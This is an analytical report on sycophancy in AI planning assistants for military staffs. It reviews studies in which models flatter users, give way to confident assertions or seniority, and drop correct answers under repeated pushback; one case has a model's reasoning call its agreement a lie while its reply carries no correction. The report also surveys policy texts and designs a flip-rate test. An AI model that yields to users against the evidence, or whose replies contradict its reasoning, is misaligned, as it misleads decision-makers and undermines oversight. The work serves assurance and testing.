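Two exercises with a model from 2024 cannot establish Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that language models are incapable, by design, of the reasoning needed for unprecedented situations. The exercises do show how an AI-assisted staff can go wrong, though the researchers describe the evidence as anecdotal. Neither account includes a matched team without AI, so the players might have clung to a colleague's bad plan just as stubbornly.

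The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, held in Stavanger on 28 November 2025 to test whether teams of people and AI are viable in wargaming.

### Why training on human approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy begins with how developers build language models. They first train a model to predict human writing, much of which is polite and avoids confrontation. They then commonly refine it using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people pick which answers they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

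Suppose a planner tells an AI model that a bridge will carry a 60-tonne tank, when its limit is 40 tonnes. If replies that agree with the planner score 7 on average and replies that correct the planner score 5, training will make agreement more common. This happens whenever agreement and reward tend to rise together, which statisticians call positive covariance, even if nobody intends it and some raters do not enjoy flattery. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal demonstration by Shapira and colleagues that training on human feedback amplifies sycophancy through this relationship.

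There is good evidence that people prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 participants, who rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models behind them more and were more inclined to use those models again. A headquarters that chose between two assistants by asking its officers which they liked would risk picking the more sycophantic one.

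Developers have known about the problem for years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy on questions of opinion increased in Google's PaLM models with model size and with training to follow instructions. Some models also agreed with wrong sums when the user did, although they could otherwise recognise them as wrong. Extra training on artificial examples, in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion, reduced the tendency.

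*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method of fixing sycophancy during training is yet established, and that even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

### How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a user's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten assertions, which varied in certainty, in whether the view was the speaker's own and in whether the sentence was negative. They put all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

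Two AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on five behaviours, including flattery and the avoidance of disagreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. This difference measures how sycophantic the replies were, not how often they were wrong, so it cannot be used as a flip rate.

Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty. Among assertions, plain statements produced the least sycophancy, statements with "I believe" produced more, and statements with "I am convinced" produced the most. Military writing is full of confident assertions; a commander's guidance, for example, is more likely to state that the main effort will be in the north than to ask whether it should be.

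The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary also reports tests of some remedies. The most effective was to have one model turn the user's assertion into a question and a separate model answer it. Having a single model do both steps worked less well, but still better than simply instructing it not to be sycophantic. Turning assertions into questions is easy for a headquarters to try. However, the researchers acknowledge that they used artificial prompts, single replies and topics without a clearly correct answer. Whether a port available to Brunssum can take a heavy brigade does have a correct answer, so a headquarters would have to check that the remedy works on such questions too.

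### What sycophancy does to the user

In a study published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues measured a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model affirms what a user has done or plans to do. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also took the user's side in 51 per cent of personal disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

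In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Personal conflicts are very different from operational planning, and some of the 11 models, including GPT-4o, are now old. But two of the details matter to a headquarters.

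Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence, and neither did a neutral, machine-like tone. Britain's rule that staff must declare their use of AI is sensible for other reasons, but a label alone will probably not protect the reader. The effect was also stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Officers may well see software as objective because it has no career or regimental loyalty to protect.

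Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A low average on everyday topics is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a colonel's opinion of a bridge.

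### Tests on models from 2026

The newest of these tests uses longer conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models on 390 sycophancy scenarios. In each, a simulated user sent five messages, repeating requests, mentioning personal experience or pushing back. A model could fail by giving in to pressure, accepting a claim because of the user's seniority, or obscuring an objection with praise. Headquarters staff would be especially likely to miss the last of these, because a reply can open with "the draft looks good" and list the fatal flaw among the minor edits.

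Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When told to put accuracy first, they over-corrected and became cold and dismissive. Because instructions change how a model behaves, an assurer should ask which ones a supplier has given its product.

The scenarios are harder than ordinary conversations, so a failure rate on them would probably overstate how often a model gives in during everyday use. Each scenario was built twice and, where possible, the version kept was one that another model had already failed. A reply also counted as a failure if a single clause needed correction.

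A planning staff can tolerate an assistant that does not respond to a tired captain's frustration. An assistant that also failed to change its answer when the captain produced a new engineering survey would be a more serious problem. Pulipaka and colleagues sensibly count this as a failure too, because otherwise a model that never changed its answers would score best.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models under more pressure. A simulated user asked a question based on a false belief, then argued for that belief for up to 25 turns, using a new argument each time. The researchers recorded a collapse when the model asserted the false belief as its own view. The table converts their results into flip rates by excluding questions the model did not answer correctly at the start.

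| Model | Correct at the start, out of 100 | Flip rate by turn 5 | Flip rate by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 48% | 97% |

Few officers would argue with an assistant 24 times about the same fact, so the figures for turn 5 are more relevant to a headquarters. By then, after four challenges, even the most resistant of these models had abandoned almost a quarter of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which could have affected its score, although a human checker agreed with 88 per cent of a sample of its verdicts.

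The models often gave in to the user while their own reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars electromagnetically, but by turn 12 it had agreed with the user that the lights weigh cars. Its written reasoning described this agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not contain one. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the analysed cases where the model gave in. Better knowledge would not have prevented those failures. A headquarters that keeps the reasoning along with the answer would at least have a chance of finding them afterwards.

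All these tests used everyday facts and civilian situations. An assistant that works from a headquarters' own documents might hold its position better because it can point to a source. It might also do worse on technical military questions because developers have had less reason to train it on them.

### Kwik's analysis of military yes-men

In *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, applied the idea of sycophancy to armed forces before most of these measurements existed. He focuses on decision-support AI for targeting and other planning tasks, and describes the paper as an initial perspective meant to guide more detailed research.

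He describes the same technical causes as the account above. Models learn from agreeable human language, and people then rate the models' answers more favourably when those answers fit their own beliefs. The Asser Institute (2025) illustrates one danger with an officer who hopes that a target is clear of civilians. The assistant confirms it, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

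Kwik argues that a sycophantic assistant can immediately aggravate its users' existing biases and, over time, lead a whole organisation to trust AI too much. The long-term harm is plausible because an assistant that agrees with everyone will get few complaints and may build an excellent reputation.

Kwik proposes reducing sycophancy through model design and user training. Developers can train a model on conversations in which somebody challenges a false assumption, and penalise it for agreeing when the user is wrong. Armed forces can teach officers about the risk and the kinds of wording that trigger agreement. Kwik considers user training necessary because design can never remove sycophancy completely. He also wants tools and procedures that limit the damage when it occurs.

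| Kwik's point | Measured or argued? |
|---|---|
| Training on human approval encourages agreement | Measured in civilian models, with a formal demonstration of the mechanism |
| Sycophancy aggravates a user's existing biases | Measured in personal disputes; argued for military decisions |
| Organisations come to trust AI too much | Argued; Cheng and colleagues measured individuals' trust, not an organisation's |
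| Changes to a model's training reduce sycophancy | Measured in a 2023 study, but no established cure by 2026 |
| Officers should avoid wording that triggers agreement | The effect of wording is measured; whether training officers works is argued |
| Procedures can limit the remaining damage | Argued |

The recent evidence supports Kwik's view that design alone is not enough. His case for training officers is less convincing, because staff under pressure may forget to word their prompts carefully. Having the software turn assertions into questions automatically, as Dubois and colleagues did, would be more reliable, with training as a backup.

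### When the commander already has a view

Rank and time pressure could link the two failures. This is an inference, because none of the studies above tested it on a military staff.

Suppose the commander at Brunssum issues guidance that a heavy brigade will land at a particular port. A planner pastes the guidance into the assistant and asks for a draft. Because the guidance is worded confidently, the assistant is more likely to agree with it, and the draft describes the port as adequate. Twenty minutes before the briefing, a logistics officer sees that the draft matches the guidance, so questioning the draft would now mean questioning the commander as well.

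The experiments on automation bias would not detect sycophancy. Kahn and colleagues counted the cases in which wrong advice made people abandon a correct answer. A sycophantic assistant instead confirms an answer that was already wrong, so nobody switches. The cadets' low error rate is therefore no evidence that they would resist an assistant that agreed with them. Their reluctance to change their minds, which protected them from bad advice, could even make sycophancy more harmful.

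Individual steps in this chain have some support. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) quotes Princeton researchers who found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* uses the term "accept-and-forget thinking" for what happens when information arrives so fast that leaders stop checking it, but it argues this point rather than testing it. Kahn and colleagues used time limits but made the pictures harder to see at the same time, so their results cannot isolate the effect of haste.

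There is even less evidence on rank. Pulipaka and colleagues test whether a model defers to senior users, but they use civilian examples such as a team leader. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts with a professor who insists that an answer is right and one who only hopes it is. Testing the same distinction with a general would be useful, because staff may treat a general's hopes as instructions.

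Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy when a prompt attributed a view to "the user" than when it used "I". A planner who writes "the commander believes" might therefore get a franker answer than the commander would get by writing "I believe".

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Defense One that people must be able to critique what they see from AI and "be sure you are not fooled". Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how its AI tools affect their users. Without such monitoring, a headquarters would have trouble noticing that its staff had stopped disagreeing with the AI.

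### Whether AI can challenge groupthink

Staffs also agree too readily when no software is involved. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to settle on a shared view instead of examining the alternatives, and rank makes it worse. A captain can ask an AI assistant for ten objections to the general's plan at any hour, and fatigue, embarrassment or concern about promotion won't affect its answer.

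American officers have reported encouraging results. The Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes students using AI to help test courses of action, which otherwise depends on static maps and manual judgements. According to Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026), such experiments sped up the wargame and significantly increased the number of options that planners explored. Planners who consider more options are less likely to settle on the first one too early.

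But the number of options is a poor measure of their variety. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write a paper for the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Defense One that language models favour the most likely responses and can discourage the intuitive thinking that experienced analysts use to spot rare exceptions. Eight options from one model may be versions of the same idea, and every headquarters that uses that model may get the same eight. The students who forgot Taiwan were using an AI assistant, and its output also omitted Taiwan.

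How staff use the assistant probably matters more than whether they have one. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they consult AI, and then to use its output to look for their own blind spots. The measurements of sycophancy suggest that a planner who wants real objections should ask the assistant what would make the plan fail, without mentioning that the plan is the commander's.

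## What the frameworks say about human-machine teaming and sycophancy

An officer who wants an AI assistant tested for automation bias can cite several texts on military AI. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, names automation bias and promises training against it, and other texts describe it in different words. There is no comparable text on sycophancy. Neither the word nor an equivalent appears in the declarations, NATO's published AI strategies, the public part of Britain's JSP 936, or the 18 human-factors requirements in TAID, the European Defence Agency's white paper.

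An assurer therefore has to derive a sycophancy test from a broader duty, such as the duty to test reliability. The table gives the closest wording in each text and a grade for each risk. "Named" means the text uses the term or describes the failure. "General duty" means a broader obligation covers the failure if someone chooses to apply it.

The grades involve some judgement. REAIM (2023), the Call to Action from The Hague, calls for training on users' reliance on AI "to avoid an undesirable effect", which is close enough to count as naming automation bias. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Seoul text, calls for personnel to be able to trust a system's outputs but does not mention that they might trust them too much.

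| Text | Closest wording | Binding? | Advice or weapons? | Automation bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Political Declaration*, 2023 | Training "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" | No | Both | Named | General duty |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Training on "user interaction and reliance on the AI systems" | No | Both | Named in other words | General duty |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Personnel should "understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" | No | Both | General duty | General duty |
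| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Advice "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" | No | Both | General duty | General duty |
| NATO, AI strategy, 2021 | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Political commitment | Both | General duty | General duty |
| NATO, revised AI strategy, 2024 | "accountability in human-machine teaming" | Political commitment | Both | Only through the 2021 principles | Only through the 2021 principles |
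| NATO, digital strategy, 2026 | "responsible use and trust in machine-supported operations" | Mainly on NATO's own bodies | Both | General duty | Only through the 2021 principles |
| European Defence Agency, TAID, 2025 | "observability, predictability, explainability, and directability" | No | Both, though its main human-factors example is an armed drone | Named in other words | General duty |
| MOD, JSP 936, 2024 | Training so that users "calibrate their trust in the system" | Yes, on ministry staff | Both | Named in other words | General duty |
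| French ethics committee, after June 2024 | Training not to accept results uncritically (paraphrase) | No | Both | Named in other words | General duty |

Unlike the Paris declaration of 2025, these texts all cover more than weapons. None is rated "absent", but that rating is easy to avoid, because a duty to test reliability covers almost any fault an assistant could have.

### How the texts describe automation bias

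Steene and Jenks (2023) give the fullest explanation of the US-led declaration's clause in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. In their definition, people with automation bias trust a machine too much and "reflexively or thoughtlessly concur" with its recommendations.

That definition does not cover failing to notice what a machine leaves out, such as the aid agency's report in the imaginary warehouse strike. A headquarters could train its staff to question every recommendation, as the commentary suggests, and they might still not look for a report missing from the summary.

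Steene and Jenks also expect people who understand a system's capabilities and limits to be less prone to the bias. The aircraft-recognition experiments suggest that a little knowledge is not enough, so an officer's attendance at a short course is weak evidence that the training worked.

The endorsing states promised to release appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration, so assurers in those states can ask what their government has published about training.

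The AI handbook from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) lists "automation bias and over-trust in machine outputs" among the risks. JAPCC addresses the handbook to commanders, who need the warning most, but the handbook has no authority to require testing.

The British Ministry of Defence's (MOD) JSP 936 warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead people into poor decisions. It adds that errors in digital systems can be harder to notice than a robot's, because these systems usually produce information rather than physical movement. When AI gives advice, MOD guidance says the team should identify other sources of the same information to help it understand how much the AI influences the decision.

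The ministry recommends, but does not require, that the risk analysis include the system's level of influence. This is a good way to think about a planning assistant. The assistant has almost total influence if its summary is an officer's only source of knowledge about 200 reports, but much less if an intelligence officer also briefs the staff every morning from the originals.

### Whether staff should trust the system more

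Several texts, including the one from Seoul, treat trust as something to increase. In its 2026 digital strategy, NATO wants to give leaders incentives to promote "digital-first mindsets" and "digital trust". A training branch could meet these aims by persuading sceptical officers to accept more of the software's output.

*Calibrated trust* is a better aim. In its human-factors annex, the European Defence Agency defines this as trust that matches how trustworthy the system is, and warns that poor calibration can lead people to monitor the system too little. The British ministry similarly wants users to calibrate their trust "under different use cases and conditions". For example, an officer who learns that the assistant copies port capacities correctly 99 times in 100 but leaves out one dissenting report in five should rely on the figures but read the reports.

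The annex illustrates the idea with a drone operator who must decide whether to let AI steer the final approach to an armoured vehicle. Her video link fails several hundred metres from the target. A teammate with a separate video feed soon tells her the drone has hit the vehicle, so she learns something about how far to trust the AI.

Planners rarely find out whether an assistant's advice was right. If it overstates a port's capacity and the operation never takes place, nobody discovers the mistake, and if a landing does go wrong, the staff may blame the weather. A headquarters that wants calibrated trust will therefore have to create the feedback itself, by planting errors in exercises and telling the staff afterwards which ones they missed.

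*Principles into Practice*, a British training card on trust in AI, presents a distinction from the researchers Heather Roff and David Danks. Users may trust a system because it behaves predictably, or because they understand the dispositions behind its behaviour. Roff and Danks were writing about autonomous weapons, but sycophancy is a good example of such a disposition. An assistant might earn the first kind of trust by answering neutral questions correctly for months, and then agree with a general who states a mistaken opinion.

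### What would satisfy NATO's "appropriate human-machine interaction"

Under NATO's principle of governability, AI applications "will allow for" appropriate human-machine interaction. NATO does not define "appropriate" in the published strategy.

The words "will allow for" are weaker than they look. If the assistant at Brunssum linked every fact in its drafts to its source, it would allow planners to check the facts, even if none of them ever opened a link. A project team could show an assessor the links and reasonably argue that it had complied.

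An assurer should ask for evidence of what people do, starting with a written division of work that shows who checks which output and when in the planning process. The assurer can easily compare this work with the time available. If a draft contains 24 cited facts and each takes five minutes to check, one planner needs two hours. A planner with 30 minutes can check six. The headquarters would then have to allow more time, assign more people or have the planner identify the six facts on which the plan depends.

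Most NATO members have also endorsed the A Coruña text, which lists training and fatigue among the factors that determine the right degree of human involvement. An assurer could use that list to argue that an interaction suited to a rested planner with a day to spare may not suit a tired planner with little time.

The case would be much stronger with usage logs showing how often planners open the sources, and a trial measuring how often they find planted faults in the time they normally have. The trial matters more, because an officer can open a document without reading it.

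NATO's later strategies add little to this. In 2024 NATO only listed accountability in human-machine teaming as an issue, though its planned test centres would be a good basis for testing people and software together. The 2026 strategy includes human-machine collaboration in NATO's vision for 2035 but does not define good collaboration.

### What JSP 936 requires of the design and training

The British clauses are the most demanding of those made public. They require the team for every AI system to follow a recognised method of human-centred design, which means finding out what users need and involving them in design and testing. Three of the method's compulsory activities would help an assurer at the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps.

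The team must identify the assistant's users and understand their characteristics. At the corps, the users would include the commander, the planners and any officers who join for a single exercise. The team must then write human-factors requirements "with associated acceptance criteria" into the project's documents. Users must also help test the system, including its software updates.

The acceptance criteria are particularly valuable because they require the team to decide what counts as good enough. MOD sets no number, so the corps must choose one. It might require planners to find at least 45 of 50 planted omissions while working at their normal pace. Finding only 30 would then fail the requirement, and a failed requirement is much harder to ignore than a general worry about automation bias.

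The team must also analyse how it has divided the work between people and AI in each of the system's operating modes. The analysis has to show that people remain accountable, and explain how they help to prevent AI bias and how the system's design supports them. A team that relies on the planner to check the output must therefore also explain what in the design makes checking practical.

The ministry's established human-factors process, which the team must follow to develop military capability, has a weakness. According to a footnote, neither the process nor its associated standard specifically addresses AI. The corps could therefore follow every step without discussing a machine that disagrees with its users, or one that fails to disagree when it should.

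Training has a similar weakness. Commanders must give all staff appropriate training and supervision until they are competent, but the training analysis only "should" consider whether users need to calibrate their trust. The ministry does consider it essential that training include unusual cases that stress people and AI together and make staff revert to other ways of working. A suitable exercise would give the assistant a forged report, let the planners discover the problem, and make them finish the plan without the assistant. The corps should record the results of the exercise as well as who attended.

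### What TAID's human-factors requirements would take to meet

The European Defence Agency treats people and AI as one *socio-technical system*, in which training, command structure and technology affect one another. Its working group observes that designers often use a human as the main backup for a machine, and asks whether that human can cope. It also doubts that faster decisions are necessarily better.

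The group suggests three criteria for assessing human-machine teams, each of which applies in both directions between human and machine. The hypothetical assistant at Larissa, which summarises threats to ships in the Red Sea, illustrates what evidence each criterion would need.

*Observability* means that the person and the AI can understand each other. The planner needs to see which reports the assistant used, and the assistant needs to receive what the planner knows, such as a convoy's new route. Testers could change the route and check whether the next summary reflects it.

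*Predictability* means that the human and the machine can each anticipate the other to some degree, including through what-if questions. A planner might ask the assistant how the threat level would change if the only radar report were false. Testers would then remove the report and check whether the assistant's new assessment matched its prediction.

*Directability* is the ability of human and machine to direct each other's behaviour, for example through delegation or an agreed division of work. A sycophantic assistant would do very well on half of this criterion because it always follows its user's direction. To meet the other half, it would sometimes have to redirect the planner, perhaps by asking them to decide between two contradictory reports before it completes the summary.

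This two-way version of directability is probably TAID's best basis for requiring an assistant to challenge its user. The working group did not have sycophancy in mind, as its examples are about allocating tasks.

The group also requires scenarios for fatigue, boredom, rest breaks, lost connections and cyber threats when a person is the main backup. Boredom may matter most at Larissa. An officer who has read 300 uneventful summaries in a row is likely to read the next one quickly, so a trial's missile warning should come near the end of a dull week.

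The group acknowledges that testing every team in every setting would be impractical without computer models that predict team performance. A headquarters the size of Larissa could not build such models. It could run trials for the two or three uses in which a missed warning would endanger a ship, and tell its commander that the other uses are untested.

### Who may disagree with whom

Several texts, including those from the British ministry and the French ethics committee, protect people who question the software. The European Defence Agency calls for a "just culture", an aviation term for an organisation where honest mistakes go unpunished so that people will report them.

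The agency's working group also wants new ways to measure crew resource management in teams that include AI. Crew resource management is another idea from aviation, where crews learn to share information and junior members learn to challenge the captain. It would transfer well to a planning staff, where an observer could count how often junior officers raised a problem with an AI draft in front of the general and record what happened next.

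NATO's 2026 strategy encourages critical thinking, but none of its principles or objectives protects a planner who delays a briefing to check a source.

These clauses all cover disagreement by people, and none requires the software to tell users when they are wrong. The gap is odd, because a junior officer who is afraid to contradict the general would benefit most from an assistant that does so first. A headquarters could fill it with one sentence in its specification: when a source contradicts something the user has asserted, the assistant must say so at the start of its reply.

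### Whether general duties already cover sycophancy

The texts can be read as needing no clause on sycophancy because their general duties already cover it. This reading is strongest for reliability. JSP 936 defines reliable behaviour as meeting its intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria". An assistant that gives a captain the correct weight limit for a bridge but confirms a general's wrong figure does not meet any sensible criterion.

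Britain also requires the team to examine the effects of "reasonable failure modes", reduce them through design where possible and report the rest to the risk owner. Sycophancy probably counts as one of these modes, because researchers have documented it in language models since at least 2023 and a competent team should foresee it. The US-led declaration and NATO's principles also cover unintended consequences.

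There is also a good drafting argument for general duties. A list of every known fault of AI would soon be out of date, and suppliers might treat anything missing from it as permitted. MOD makes a similar point about its own list of AI techniques, calling any attempt at completeness "futile".

The duties on bias are a much less convincing basis for addressing sycophancy. A tendency to favour the user's opinion is a bias in the ordinary sense, but NATO explains its principle in terms of traits such as gender and ethnicity, the British ministry mainly discusses unfair outcomes and discrimination, and Steene and Jenks list race, religion and sex as examples for the US-led declaration. Their list is open-ended, so an assurer could argue for including sycophancy, but a supplier who had tested for discrimination could argue just as plausibly that it had done what was asked.

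Duties on training help only indirectly, because they change the officers and not the assistant.

The opposing view is that people do not test for a failure that nobody has named. Suppose an assistant answers 190 of 200 neutral questions correctly, and the testers record that its 95 per cent accuracy meets the reliability requirement. If they had added a wrong opinion to each question, the assistant might have abandoned 57 of its 190 correct answers, a flip rate of 30 per cent. Even if all ten of its original mistakes had become correct answers, it would then have answered only 143 of the 200 questions correctly. The general duty covers this fault, but a test using only neutral questions would not reveal it.

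TAID is evidence for this view, because its list of properties includes reliability but its sample risks do not include sycophancy. The omission is understandable, since many of the examples concern image recognition tasks such as identifying tanks, where sycophancy does not arise. But a project team that starts from the same list will probably overlook sycophancy too.

Some general aims could even make sycophancy worse:

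- The British ministry suggests considering training in which people and AI "learn from each other's behaviours". An assistant that learns from a general who dislikes bad news may learn to leave it out. The ministry does require case-by-case assurance of the resulting team, which would be the place to look for this.
- The European Defence Agency wants AI that is more responsive to "the user's current state and requirements". This is helpful if a tired officer gets a shorter summary, but harmful if an impatient one gets fewer objections.
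- The British practitioner's handbook asks developers to consider how acceptable a system is to its users, according to Whittaker. People tend to rate sycophantic answers highly, so a satisfaction survey could reward the fault.

These three aims are reasonable, but a team could pursue them all in good faith and end up with a more agreeable assistant that gives worse advice.

Naming automation bias in a policy does not guarantee that anyone will test for it. Most NATO members have endorsed the US-led declaration, which includes a clause on automation bias, but NATO has published no trial of how often Maven's users accept wrong advice. The clause requires training, which a state can provide without measuring its effect.

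The first reading is right on the wording alone, because the duties on reliability and failure analysis already give an assurer enough authority to demand a sycophancy test without a new declaration. But the second reading is the better guide to what project teams will do if nobody intervenes. The practical answer is to name sycophancy in the document testers use most directly, usually the hazard analysis or the contract, which should also set a maximum flip rate and name a person who must accept the result. Adding the word to another declaration would probably achieve less.

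### What the unpublished documents may add

These findings apply only to public texts, and much of the detailed guidance is not public. That includes Part 2 of JSP 936, although *Supporting Resources* tells outside teams to ask their contact at the ministry or its science laboratory for access. The ministry had also prepared internal sets of assurance questions by November 2024. Any of this non-public guidance might cover sycophancy.

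NATO has published only summaries of its 2021 and 2024 AI strategies and has not published its responsible AI toolkit. Allied Command Operations may have its own directives on how staff should check Maven's output. National orders in Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and elsewhere may be more specific than the international texts those states have accepted.

An officer with access to internal directives could settle much of this in an afternoon. The search should include "deference", "anchoring", "leading questions" and "over-reliance" as well as "sycophancy", since drafters of the public texts often describe a problem without using its usual name. If an internal directive does cover sycophancy, the headquarters should give the relevant passage to the supplier, who cannot otherwise build a system to meet it.

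## Testing a planning assistant for sycophancy

An assurer who has written a maximum flip rate into a contract still needs a test of whether the assistant meets it. Suppose the headquarters at Brunssum is about to receive the imaginary assistant that summarises reports and answers planning questions. All figures below for this assistant and its users are illustrative.

The assurance case has one top claim, that the assistant's advice stays sound when the commander has stated a preference. Advice counts as sound here if it matches an answer that experienced planners agreed on beforehand. The top claim depends on four smaller ones:

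- The commander's view rarely makes the assistant abandon a correct answer.
- Planners catch enough of the errors that remain.
- The most serious errors almost never happen.
- The assistant still changes its answer when the commander is right.

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, advises assurers to look for negative evidence by trying to make a system misbehave. If they find none, they probably haven't looked hard enough. The main test at Brunssum therefore makes it easy for the assistant to agree with a commander who is wrong.

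### Asking every question twice

The testers write 400 planning questions, such as whether a port can unload a heavy brigade in three days, and supply the documents needed to answer them. They ask each question neutrally, then ask it again in a fresh session with only one sentence added. If the agreed answer is that the port cannot, the added sentence is "The commander believes that it can."

The wrong view used in the test has to be believable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) used a separate model to pick the wrong answer which that model rated most likely. Brunssum could use mistakes that planners made in past exercises.

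| | Right with the commander's view | Wrong with the commander's view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when neutral | 280 | 60 | 340 |
| Wrong when neutral | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 292 | 108 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 340 out of 400 (85 per cent) to 292 (73 per cent), a loss of 12 percentage points. To find the margin of error, the testers score each question +1 if its answer turned wrong, −1 if it turned right and 0 if neither happened. The average score is (60 − 12) ÷ 400 = 0.12, which is the loss. The remaining steps are:

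- variance = (60 + 12) ÷ 400 − 0.12² = 0.1656
- standard error = √(0.1656 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0203
- 95 per cent interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.0203, or about 8 to 16 points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method because it accounts for some questions being hard in both versions. If the testers treated the two runs as unrelated sets of questions, the interval would widen to about 6 to 18 points.

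A second check, the McNemar test, uses only the 72 answers that changed. If the commander's view made no difference, about half should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is (60 − 12)² ÷ 72 = 32, far above 3.84, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If only a handful of answers change, testers should use the "mid-p" version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found works well in small samples.

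The flip rate is 60 ÷ 340, or 17.6 per cent. It is higher than the 12-point loss because its denominator excludes the 60 questions the assistant initially got wrong, and its numerator does not subtract the 12 answers that improved.

Testers should report answers the assistant changes after rechecking its work separately from those it changes without visible working. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models on arithmetic and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and corrected itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any working. A single count of changed answers would hide this difference.

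### Separating sycophancy from chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may answer the same question differently the second time. The testers therefore run the 400 neutral questions again. Suppose 17 of the 340 correct answers become wrong and 17 of the 60 wrong answers become right. Sycophancy cannot explain these changes, because nobody stated a view. The 17 new errors are 5 per cent of 340, which leaves about 12.6 percentage points of the 17.6 per cent flip rate attributable to the commander's view.

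The 12-point loss needs no such correction. Random changes turn about as many answers right as wrong, so on average they cancel out when the testers compare two totals. The flip rate counts changes in one direction only, so without the correction an erratic assistant would look sycophantic. On some of Huang and Zhang's longer arithmetic problems, Haiku changed up to 26 per cent of its answers when simply asked again.

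Repeating each question makes the results steadier, but only up to a point, because some of the variance comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times halves the variance, while unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of the original variance. The testers should average the repeats for each question before analysing the results, so that 400 questions asked five times count as 400 questions, not 2,000. They should also leave the model's temperature (its randomness setting) as planners will use it, because lowering it can change the answers as well as steady them.

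Related questions cause a similar problem. Suppose the 400 questions come from 40 scenarios, with ten about each. If the assistant misreads one scenario, it may get all ten wrong. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. The same increase would widen the Brunssum interval from 8–16 points to roughly 0–24, and the test would barely establish a loss. Writing more scenarios would help more than adding questions to the existing ones.

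The interval also applies only to questions like those in the test. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of questions they represent. If planners mostly ask about enemy intentions, 400 questions about ports are the wrong sample, however carefully the testers analyse the results.

### Varying how the commander's view appears

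One sentence is too narrow a test, because the commander may also reply to the assistant's answer, either by asserting the opposite or by questioning it. Huang and Zhang tried both kinds of reply on eleven models that had just answered moral questions, and the two resulting rankings of the models were almost unrelated. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 points, while a mild challenge moved them by 5. For Haiku the figures were 13 and 22. A supplier could truthfully report only the test that made its model look better, so the contract should require both.

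Testers also can't easily predict which tone will have the most effect. Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy when users sounded more certain. But *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found that claims of certainty persuaded models less than plain statements did when the models were told that other AI models unanimously disagreed with them. The testers should therefore include the wordings "believes", "is certain" and "has decided".

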